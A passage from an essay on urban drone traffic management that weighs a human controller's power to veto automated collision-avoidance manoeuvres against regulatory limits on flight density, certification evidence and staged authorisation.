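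A veto can also do harm. Software might make a million manoeuvres to keep drones apart and get ten of them wrong. If a supervisor stops five of the ten but also cancels one in 10,000 of the correct manoeuvres, the supervisor makes about 100 mistakes. The veto then reduces total harm only if a wrongly cancelled manoeuvre does less than a twentieth of the harm of a software error. When drones are close to colliding, the two kinds of mistake could be equally harmful.

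Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for both the power to reject software's advice and the power to interrupt a manoeuvre it has started. In the conventional example, software recommends and the controller decides, so if the controller rejects the advice, the aircraft continues on its present path. Over a city, the software would already be turning the drone, and cancelling the turn could send it back towards the other aircraft. The conventional example therefore supports letting controllers reject advice, but it is weak evidence that they should be able to interrupt a manoeuvre.

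Supporters of the veto reasonably reply that a city chooses its traffic density and could allow fewer flights if 1,000 an hour leave no time for a person to intervene. Halving the traffic would reduce conflicts, because it would cut the number of possible pairs of flights to about a quarter. But two drones on a collision course would still approach each other just as fast. To give a person time for each conflict, the city would need slower drones or much wider spacing, which would bring back the limits of conventional control.

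The case for limits also has a weakness, because the evidence needed to authorise the system is hard to collect. SafeTeam's risk assistant uses a limit of one collision in ten million flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, an authority would need about 30 million flight hours without a collision. A city with 167 drones in the air day and night would take more than 20 years to accumulate those hours. The authority would instead have to rely on simulations, near-collisions and assumptions about how often a near-collision becomes a collision.

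Choosing the right limit is also hard. In a study of en route control that Kopardekar describes, the number of aircraft explained 63% of the variation in workload ratings in the best case and 13% in the worst. A measure built from 52 variables, including climbing aircraft and converging paths, explained 84% and 32% in the same cases. A limit of 500 drones an hour could likewise be too low for parallel routes and too high where routes cross.

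The argument for limits is stronger for individual manoeuvres in dense traffic, because a person's veto may come too late to protect anyone. Decisions such as closing a corridor or reopening a district leave several minutes, so speed is no reason to deny people an override. If people are to control the system through limits, they must be able to tighten them quickly. The coordinator needs the power to stop take-offs at once, and the authority should suspend the system when near-collisions exceed a rate fixed in advance. The authority could begin by authorising 300 flights an hour and require the provider to apply again, with three months of results, for each increase.
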